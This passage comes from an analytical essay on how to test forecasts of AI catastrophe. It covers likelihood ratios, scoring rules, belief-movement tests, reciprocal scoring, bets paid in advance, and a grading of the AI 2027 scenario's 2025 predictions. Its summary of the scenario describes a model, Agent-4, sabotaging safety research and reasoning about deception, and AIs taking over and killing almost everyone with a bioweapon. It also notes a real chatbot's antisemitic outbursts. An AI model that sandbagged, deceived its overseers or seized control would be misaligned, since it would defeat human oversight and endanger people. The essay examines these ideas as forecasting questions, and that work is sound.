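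Some critics object that a precise figure suggests knowledge nobody has. Alexander replies that a probability describes how likely an outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate. A person should give heads a 50% chance if a coin is fair, and also if they suspect it is biased but don't know which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the estimate can ask.

The two coins differ in how much new evidence should change the probability of heads on the next toss. After ten heads in a row, it should stay at 50% for the coin known to be fair but rise to 92% for the other coin, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely beforehand. So a critic can learn a good deal about a P(doom) by asking what evidence would change it, and by how much.

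Alexander's main example is Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, giving a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. He argues that 17% is better than some other number because the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters independently arrive at similar figures, and the number rises and falls sensibly with the news. He adds that an oil trader who relied on such numbers would make better decisions over the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If critics want to reserve "probability" for coins and urns, Alexander offers to say "shmrobability" and keep using the numbers in the same way.

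P(doom) does worse on this list than an impeachment forecast. Nobody can count how often 10% forecasts of extinction come true, and no trader can profit from them in the long run. Independent forecasters also disagree widely, as the 2022 tournament showed. The only item left is how forecasters respond to news, which outsiders can check. Alexander grants that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. This is a good argument for stating the number, but it does not give the number the authority that Samotsvety earned on other questions.

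### What quiet years can show

An observation that cannot refute a probability may still favour one forecaster over another. The strength of that support is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. Multiplying the old odds between the two forecasters by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose one person gives catastrophe within ten years a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and no catastrophe happens in that time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.90, so an onlooker who started at even odds between the two forecasts should now give the 10% forecast a 47% chance of being the better one. The shift is small because both forecasters thought a catastrophe was unlikely. If a catastrophe did happen and the onlooker survived, the ratio would be 100 and the onlooker should move to 99%.

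If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and the chance of n years in a row without a catastrophe is 0.9^(n/10). That chance falls below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, after about 284 years.

Higher forecasts with shorter deadlines are much easier to test. Christiano gave a 50% risk over three years for full-speed development, which is about 21% a year. Three years without a catastrophe would give a likelihood ratio of 0.51 for that forecast against a forecast of 1% over the same period. Someone who first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then give the 50% forecast a 34% chance of being right, and a 20% chance after three more years without a catastrophe.

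| Forecast | Rival forecast for the same period | Likelihood ratio after one quiet period | Even odds become | Quiet years until their chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | 0.1% | 0.90 | 47% | about 284 |
| 15% in three years | 1% | 0.86 | 46% | about 55 |
| 20% in one year | 1% | 0.81 | 45% | about 13 |
| 50% in three years | 1% | 0.51 | 34% | about 13 |

Forecasts that give a high probability and a short deadline are therefore testable to a useful degree. Someone who kept forecasting a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years would lose most of their credibility after about a decade without one. Forecasts with a low probability and a long deadline are barely testable. Rejecting a forecast of 10% per decade at the 5% level would take 284 years without a catastrophe, and no AI technology would stay the same for that long.

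The test also assumes constant risk, so it is weaker than it looks for the many forecasters who expect the danger to grow. *My AI Opinions* describes the future Alexander finds most likely, in which AI able to do 90% of knowledge work arrives in 2031 and the "point of no return", after which people could not plausibly stop a hostile AI, comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. He expects no catastrophe before then, so years without one hardly count against his forecast. If forecasters published a risk for each year instead of a single total, readers could see in advance when years without a catastrophe would start to count. They would also notice if a forecaster kept postponing the dangerous years.

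### Extinction, prevention and void conditions

Proper scoring rules normally reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but not when the forecast is about extinction, because nobody would be left to score it. If a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is q, announces p, and is scored only if people survive, the expected Brier penalty is (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would announce no risk, whatever they believed. The rules work as intended only for disasters with survivors, such as a takeover that leaves most people alive.

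A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence for the lower forecast. Some philosophers doubt that survival is evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed the alternative, but the revolver example suggests otherwise. Suppose the player and a bystander both think the revolver is equally likely to be empty or to have one cartridge in its six chambers. After one harmless pull of the trigger, the bystander should lower the chance that it is loaded from 50% to about 45%. The player knows everything the bystander knows, so it would be odd for them to disagree.

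A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, remark that it would be "poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable train-wreck." Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe within three years a 50% chance if governments ignore the danger and 2% if they act, while a sceptic gives 1% in both cases. If governments act and no catastrophe occurs, the likelihood ratio of forecaster to sceptic is 0.99, which is almost no evidence about who was right. If governments do nothing and no catastrophe occurs, the ratio is 0.51, which favours the sceptic by about two to one. Observers therefore have to record both whether anyone heeded the warning and what happened afterwards, using criteria that both sides agreed in advance.

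Comparing forecasts with and without a slowdown can give a misleading estimate of how much the slowdown would help. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, even while being sure that masks save lives.

The same could happen with AI. Imagine that alarming events occur in 20% of possible futures, where the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a slowdown and 20% with one. In the other 80%, the risk is 2% without a slowdown and 1% with one. Developers slow down in nine out of ten alarming futures but only one in ten calm ones. Slowing down halves the risk in both kinds of future, yet the correct forecast is 14% if developers slow down and 3% if they do not. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if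 the policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. That question is more useful to a government, but nobody can check the whole answer, because only one of the futures happens.

A forecast can also stop applying, as Christiano's coin flip would if developers slowed down. Alexander's forecasts in *My AI Opinions* are less likely to do so because they cover more than one case. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity if companies keep up their current safety efforts, and a 50% chance if companies do only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

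A forecaster can avoid the problem by covering every case and saying how likely each one is. For example, they might give full-speed development a 30% chance, with a 50% risk of catastrophe if it happens and 2% if it does not, for an overall forecast of 16.4%. Whatever developers do, one of the two conditional forecasts will apply, and others can also score the 30% forecast.

### How a rational forecaster's numbers move

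Some checks on a forecaster don't require knowing the outcome. A consistent forecaster's credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold tomorrow. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this rule into a test of how much people change their minds. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

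The proof takes one line. When a credence changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The average of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty at the start (0.25 × 0.75).

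Suppose someone's P(doom) for a fixed date goes from 10% to 25%, 5%, 30% and back to 10%. The changes are 15, 20, 25 and 20 percentage points, so the movement is 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.165. The uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so all this movement has not reduced it overall.

That looks suspicious, but one such record proves little, because a rational person can receive alarming news and then learn that it was wrong. By Augenblick and Rabin's bound, a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. Our forecaster would have to repeat the cycle ten times to exceed 1.64.

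The test is more powerful when researchers pool many records and ask whether, on average, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the pooled test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 19 records like the one above. The records should also be largely independent, because 19 people revising their P(doom) after the same news would provide much less information than 19 people forecasting different events.

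Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' credences moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a personal habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much. One likely cause is that people overreact to weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in market data, along with underreaction to strong evidence. People who follow AI news daily see a great deal of weak evidence, so they may change their forecasts too much.

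Few people have published a P(doom) that can be tested this way. The event, the conditions and the final date all have to stay the same, so figures from different interviews can rarely be treated as updates to one forecast. "Within ten years", for example, refers to a later date each time someone repeats it. If the date is fixed and the risk is steady, a 10% forecast should fall to about 5% after five years without a catastrophe and 1% after nine. A forecaster who still says 10% with a year to go should be able to point to bad news that explains why the number hasn't fallen.

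Forecasts of extinction are also harder to test this way, because nobody would be left to record the cases in which extinction happened. When a steady-risk forecast falls from 10% to zero over ten quiet years, the movement is only about 0.001, while uncertainty falls by 0.09. The two balance on average only if the data include the one case in ten where catastrophe strikes and the forecast jumps to 100%. Without those cases, a researcher would conclude that even rational forecasters change their minds too little. The test is therefore better at detecting people who change their minds too much.

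The test also doesn't detect forecasts that are consistently wrong. A person who says 10% for years passes, because the forecast shows zero movement and zero fall in uncertainty. Someone who reasons perfectly from a mistaken picture of how AI works also passes.

### Predicting other forecasters

Another check that needs no outcome is reciprocal scoring, in which people predict one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues tested it in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, and another that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that the prizes depended on luck.

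On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the group judged by outcomes, −0.52 for the group judged by the panel's forecasts and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group judged by outcomes did slightly better than the group judged by the panel's forecasts. So judging people by a panel's forecasts can motivate them about as well as ordinary scoring does, at least on questions with answers a few weeks away.

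Karger and colleagues also used the method on questions that nobody could fully check. In August 2020, two teams with excellent records forecast how many Americans would die of Covid, both in a baseline case and under each of 13 policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined baseline forecast was far too low. The median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but almost 379,000 people died in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

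The method can also encourage herding. In Karger and colleagues' illustration, three people win a prize if they give the same answer about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer if the others keep theirs. Careful work is the only stable choice if everyone knows that at least one person will do it and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer.

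Careful people disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, despite months of discussion and cash rewards for persuading others. When there is no agreed answer, forecasters can easily copy a published median, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned.

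Reciprocal scoring also penalises people for using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. A large team will not help an engineer who has seen confidential test results at an AI company. Of the 19 people who completed a survey after the Covid exercise, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

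The tournament's organisers found that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Good judges may see less danger, but participants with typical views may also have had an easier task, because people often guess what others think from their own opinions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves call scores for predicting others' views a "silver standard", and would trust them only where they help reduce noise or bias, or help predict observable outcomes.

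A much simpler check is to ask the same question in different words. In the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the wording, but did not know by how much. Until someone runs the same comparison on experts, it is unclear how much their 1% and 10% figures depend on the percentage scale.

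### Bets paid in advance

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the pessimist, who could never collect. The solution is for the optimist to pay the pessimist now, and for the pessimist to pay out later only if things turn out fine. Econlib (2012), an economics website, called this an "uninsurance policy".

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Under the terms given in Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still alive on its surface. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a second bet with Greg Colbourn on the same terms, except that Caplan paid $250 and would be owed $500.

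Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, with no repayment if the world ends. How much credence in doom we can infer from taking the bet depends on the interest rate the borrower could get elsewhere. Someone who could borrow at 2% above inflation would gain from Caplan's terms only if they thought the world had more than a 35% chance of ending by 2030. Someone who could borrow only at 6% might accept the terms even with no fear of AI.

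Smaller probabilities barely affect the interest rate. If loans normally cost 2% above inflation, a person who expects a 10% risk over ten years should be willing to pay up to 3.1% a year for an uninsurance loan. A lender who puts the risk at 0.1% should want just over 2.0%, so the two rates differ by only about one percentage point. A person who expects a 50% risk over three years should be willing to pay up to 28.5% a year, while a lender who puts that risk at 1% should want about 2.3%. Bets, like years without a catastrophe, distinguish forecasters much better when the probabilities are high and the deadlines are short.

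Doubts about repayment can easily outweigh a difference of one point. Econlib suggested that a pessimist who takes $1 for a dozen years might have to promise $2 with collateral and perhaps $4 without it, or about 6% a year compared with 12%. Collateral is also hard to arrange. In the comments on the post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 if a building or something similar secured the money, but another had heard secondhand from a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract. A pessimist who sets aside $20,000 to guarantee repayment of $10,000 also loses the main benefit of the deal, which is having more money to spend before the catastrophe.

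A bettor can also lose by getting the timing wrong. *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of someone who bets on collapse between 2028 and 2030. The economy booms in those years instead, and a rogue AI causes the collapse in 2032. The pessimist has to pay in 2030, two years before the collapse shows they were right about the danger.

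## The view that a dated scenario is a better thing to test

Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe, or settle a bet on it, until its deadline. Some forecasters therefore also describe what they expect to happen before then, so that readers can compare the scenario with events. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), runs from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligent AI and beyond. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

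People who warn only that AI may one day take over commit themselves to very little. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also wrote that AI would surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, and that this would make algorithmic progress at the leading company about four times as fast. If AI surpasses those programmers but progress does not speed up that much, readers will know, before any takeover, that the authors overestimated how much AI research depends on programming. The authors invited critics to find where the story first goes wrong and write their own continuation from there.

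Supporters of dated scenarios also value what an author learns by writing one. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a possibility he had dismissed as crazy can start to look sensible once he has worked through each step, while a plausible one can turn out to have plot holes he can't fix. He recommends using scenarios alongside ordinary probability forecasts.

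### Kokotajlo's first scenario

Kokotajlo first tried the method in *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, then wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as storytellers usually do. He expected reality to diverge from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to show a scenario they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

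Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, found 35 predictions in the scenario's chapters for 2022 to 2024. He judged 19 completely correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share he judged completely correct fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. One of the clearest mistakes was the prediction that new factories would ease the shortage of AI chips by 2024.

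Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Even the number of predictions in a scenario depends on who reads it. He counted "the hype is building" as a prediction, which another grader might have left out. When he asked an AI model to list the predictions, it found two that he had missed and proposed six that he rejected.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story in the interview with Collier. He had expected companies to build AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The agents came at about the right time, but developers had trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead. He had also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political territories. He said that he had probably been wrong, but that the propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone realising, because the people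 who run bot networks don't publish their results. If so, nobody can grade the prediction, even though it has a date.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the sequel, said of Kokotajlo's 2021 story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", then listed several exceptions. Spicer's count is more modest but still impressive for a story about a technology that hardly anyone had used. The story's success is weaker evidence for the method in general, because people are more likely to hear about scenarios that proved accurate than about those that failed. Kokotajlo admits that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

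### The story and its two endings

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable in 2025 but speed up its research in 2026. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI surpasses the best human coders in March, the best human AI researchers in August, and everyone at every cognitive task by December. In October a whistleblower reveals signs that the newest model is working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down.

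In the "race" ending the committee carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, and people keep control. The authors thought the race ending was more plausible. Lifland told Filan (2026), on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, that they added the slowdown ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a version in which people had more than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't make the international politics believable.

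The story has two endings and is compatible with both extinction and survival, so nothing that happens in 2030 can refute it on the question of catastrophe. To score the authors on that question, a reader would need their probability for each ending and for extinction after an AI takeover. Lifland puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at less than 50% and recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

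The website also has separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals and the speed of progress. The forecast of computing power went almost directly into the story. The authors finished the forecast of when AI would automate coding later, and used it mainly to explain their reasoning, so an error in it would not necessarily mean an error in the story.

### Grading one passage

The late 2025 chapter shows how much of such a story a grader can use. It describes OpenBrain's new model, Agent-1, and how the company tries to make it behave well.

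| Claim about late 2025 | Kind of claim | What a grader would need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind | Numeric | An agreed way to measure the gap |
| OpenBrain used 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train its latest public model | Numeric | Training figures, which companies seldom publish |
| Its new data centres will be able to train a model with 10²⁸ operations | Numeric | Details of the hardware |
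| Agent-1 is "great at helping with AI research" | Vague | A threshold for "great" |
| Agent-1 could give substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons | Vague | A threshold for "substantial" |
| OpenBrain has written rules for its models and trains them to follow the rules | Already true in April 2025 | Nothing new |
| AIs in ordinary use no longer misbehave as badly as some did in 2023 and 2024 | Checkable, but loosely defined | A way to rank incidents by severity |
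| Researchers cannot tell whether Agent-1 is committed to honesty or only appears to be | Bears on the catastrophe | A way to find out what an AI wants |

A scenario that gives numbers can still be hard to grade. *AI 2027* describes 10²⁸ operations as a thousand times the figure for GPT-4, but it also gives GPT-4's figure as 2 × 10²⁵, which makes the ratio 500. Even precise figures are of little use if companies keep the real ones secret. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and could only estimate whether any company had carried out a much larger training run than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5.

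They also admitted that the claim about written rules was an easy prediction, because companies already had such rules. Claims like this can inflate a score. If four of a chapter's ten claims are already true when the author writes it, and three of the other six come true, a grader who counts all ten will report seven out of ten, although the author was right about only half of the claims that were in doubt.

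A footnote to the claim about misbehaviour excluded cases in which users had encouraged the AI. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok had antisemitic outbursts, partly because users had prompted it and partly on its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo call this a potential counterexample but do not settle whether it counts. The footnote was a sensible precaution, but it was not written with mixed cases in mind.

The last claim in the table, that researchers could not tell in 2025 whether an AI was really honest, is the most relevant to catastrophe. Grading it reveals little about the danger, though, because it could be true of either a safe AI or a dangerous one. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that graders can score benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but can't grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

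The reader's point holds for 2025 but not for the whole story. In the chapter for September 2027, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-3 to test its successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as though they had been sabotaging it. Tools that monitor Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception when it has no reason to. Real researchers could look for such signs before any catastrophe. But the evidence in the story is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's staff disagree about what it means. Real researchers might too.

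### The most likely year and the median

2027 was, or was close to, the single year in which the authors thought AI was most likely to surpass people. Many readers took it to be the year by which the authors expected this to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and leaves 45% for later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. This forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

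AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two main authors' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all cognitive tasks. When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the team began writing. According to Astral Codex Ten, they kept 2027 in the scenario because he still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that AI would develop at least that quickly.

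The supporting forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), is about an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Three sets of forecasters gave dates for it, and *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* reports their 80% ranges. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave the latest median date, and Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains why the company expects slower progress.

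| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

A forecast of a date can have a median because dates have an order. Whole scenarios have no such order, so there is no median scenario, although Kokotajlo posted his 2021 scenario under the title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*.

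A story in which the most likely thing always happened would be too calm to be typical. Lifland gave Filan the example of a startling event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always wrote down the most likely outcome would leave it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63% (1 − 0.97³³). The scenario's authors instead tried to choose the most likely option on the most important questions and to fill in the rest plausibly, knowing that most of the details would be wrong. Lifland gives the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

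Much of the press coverage left out these distinctions. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that its forecasters were once confident about 2027. Several newspapers had also exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but a reader who took 2027 from the title as the starting point would have added another year to the delay. In a comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team reported that it had contacted all the publications and that the only one to reply denied any mistake. Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts again in the first months of 2026, this time moving their dates for a superhuman coder earlier, according to FutureSearch (2026).

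The authors are partly to blame. They put the year in the title and called the story their "best guess" on its first page, and they concede that they did not display their medians prominently. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining the difference.

### Rescaling the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a method in which the forecaster writes a detailed scenario of the future, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it or going in a different direction entirely. If they are roughly following it, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and speeds up or slows down the rest of it to match.

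If progress has run at a fraction r of the story's pace, an event set t months after publication should take t/r months. The story sets superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which stretches 32 months to 49 and moves superintelligence to May 2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved it to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August their estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%.

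The estimate depends on how the authors combine their predictions. Seven of the 15 numeric predictions concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative than what AIs can do, so they average the results by category. Any average can also hide the kind of error that a scenario is supposed to reveal. If revenue grew twice as fast as in the story and coding ability half as fast, the average might look about right even though the authors had misunderstood how the two are connected.

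Simple rescaling gives these dates for different speeds:

| Pace compared with the story | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 50% | February 2029 | August 2030 |
| 25% | December 2032 | December 2035 |
| 10% | June 2044 | December 2051 |

### What would count against the authors' view

Lifland and Kokotajlo say they filled *AI 2027* with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and many of its claims fit that description. For example, the story as written is false if no superhuman coder exists by the end of March 2027. But they never expected every detail to come true, so refuting the exact story would be only weak evidence against their broader view that AI will soon automate AI research, improve very quickly and perhaps escape human control.

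A delay does not count heavily against that view either. On Alexander's reading, the authors gave about an 80% chance to AI developing more slowly than in the story. If a sceptic gave 99%, a slower outcome has a likelihood ratio of 0.81, which lowers an undecided reader's probability that the authors' forecast is the better one from 50% to 45%. As the table shows, rescaling can accommodate any delay, so a forecaster could keep stretching the story for decades without giving up the ending.

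Lifland and Kokotajlo can reply that the main question of their review was the pace of progress, and that they treat the result as one more way to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. Rescaling is reasonable for that purpose, since progress at half the expected speed is a reason to push back the date without concluding that powerful AI will never arrive. But sceptics doubt that AI progress leads to a takeover at all, and measuring its speed can't settle that.

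The third step, checking the direction, is supposed to catch a story that is wrong about what happens, not just how fast. The authors did not specify how far events would have to stray before they stopped rescaling, but they did set one rough limit in the story. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, which the authors thought could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. If it took much longer than five years, their account of how AI speeds up its own development would be in doubt. Lifland has since become less certain. He told Filan he sees about a 20% chance that superintelligence would come ten years or more after fully automated coding.

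Other forecasters have set firmer limits. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an earlier essay of that name, lists in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. The AI Futures Project could similarly announce, for example, that it will drop its account of rapid self-improvement if a company automates all its coding and, two years later, its research is less than twice as fast as before.

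The supporting forecasts are easier to score than the story because they contain probabilities. Jurkovic gave a superhuman coder a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. FutureSearch's median and range imply a chance of between 10% and 50% by the same date. If none arrives by then, the likelihood ratio favours FutureSearch by at most 1.8 to one (0.9 ÷ 0.5). If one does, it favours Jurkovic by up to five to one (0.5 ÷ 0.1). However, Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes that no government or company deliberately slows AI down and that nothing seriously disrupts the chip supply, so a delay from either cause would not count against it.

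Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores show. Its example is Lifland and Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded. To learn which of them is right, an observer needs events that they predict differently, and these would be easiest to find by comparing a scenario from each. Lifland told Filan that some people did submit alternatives to *AI 2027*, but that he was disappointed by how few were good.

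## What checking AI 2027 has shown

Graders have had to test *AI 2027* against events alone because there is no detailed rival to compare it with. The most thorough check is Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026. They converted each of the 15 numeric predictions into a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%. They didn't score the descriptive claims but judged most of them to be on schedule. In July they added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%.

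| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | three to nine months | two months at most |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real bugs in software. The best score was 72% when AI 2027 was published. AI 2027 predicted a rise of 13 points within a few months, but the score rose by only 2.5, about ten points less than predicted. By the end of the year the best score was 81%. Forecasters in a separate survey had expected 88% by then, so AI 2027 wasn't unusual in overestimating progress on this test.

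OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, while its valuation grew at 44% of the scenario's pace. The average of the two was 80%, which hides the gap between them. By spring 2026, revenue was further ahead of the scenario and valuations had roughly caught up with it.

The worst grade was for the prediction that matters most to the plot. In the story, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and this speed-up later leads to superintelligence. The authors gave the prediction a pace of 17%. One essayist took this to mean that AI was giving researchers only 17% of the predicted help. Kokotajlo replied that the help had grown about as quickly as he expected, but from a lower starting point, because the team had since lowered its estimate for early 2025. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the authors were comparing two educated guesses.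 Their evidence was mixed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI made them twice as fast at coding.

The descriptive passages did better. AI 2027 correctly predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that few people would end up using, and that coding agents would start to work more like employees. But some of its wording was loose enough to dispute. It describes companies as "frequently" updating their models, and its authors pointed out that new versions were coming out more often. One reader had taken the passage to mean retraining every day or week, and gave it a B or B minus.

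### How grading choices change the result

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined their results. Grouping the predictions into categories and averaging those gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but this method gives almost half the weight to computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the first method, which made their story look worse. If the story's timeline is simply rescaled, 58% puts superintelligence in November 2029 and 84% puts it in June 2028.

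An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Progress that the scenario expected to take about five months therefore took about six, which is roughly 83% of the predicted pace. The reviewer acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

Coding time horizons show the problem most clearly. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. They grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, but the graph contained an error. A reader who had saved the graph in April 2025 to check the forecast later would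 have concluded that progress was a third slower than forecast, when it was slightly faster than in the model run.

### A critic reads the code

A computational physicist had already objected to the graph in 2025, in a long critique of the model behind the date for the superhuman coder. The simpler of the model's two versions extends the trend in time horizons until they are long enough for such an AI. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a chance of about 40% to exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same time, and about 40% to faster growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all later doublings together with it take

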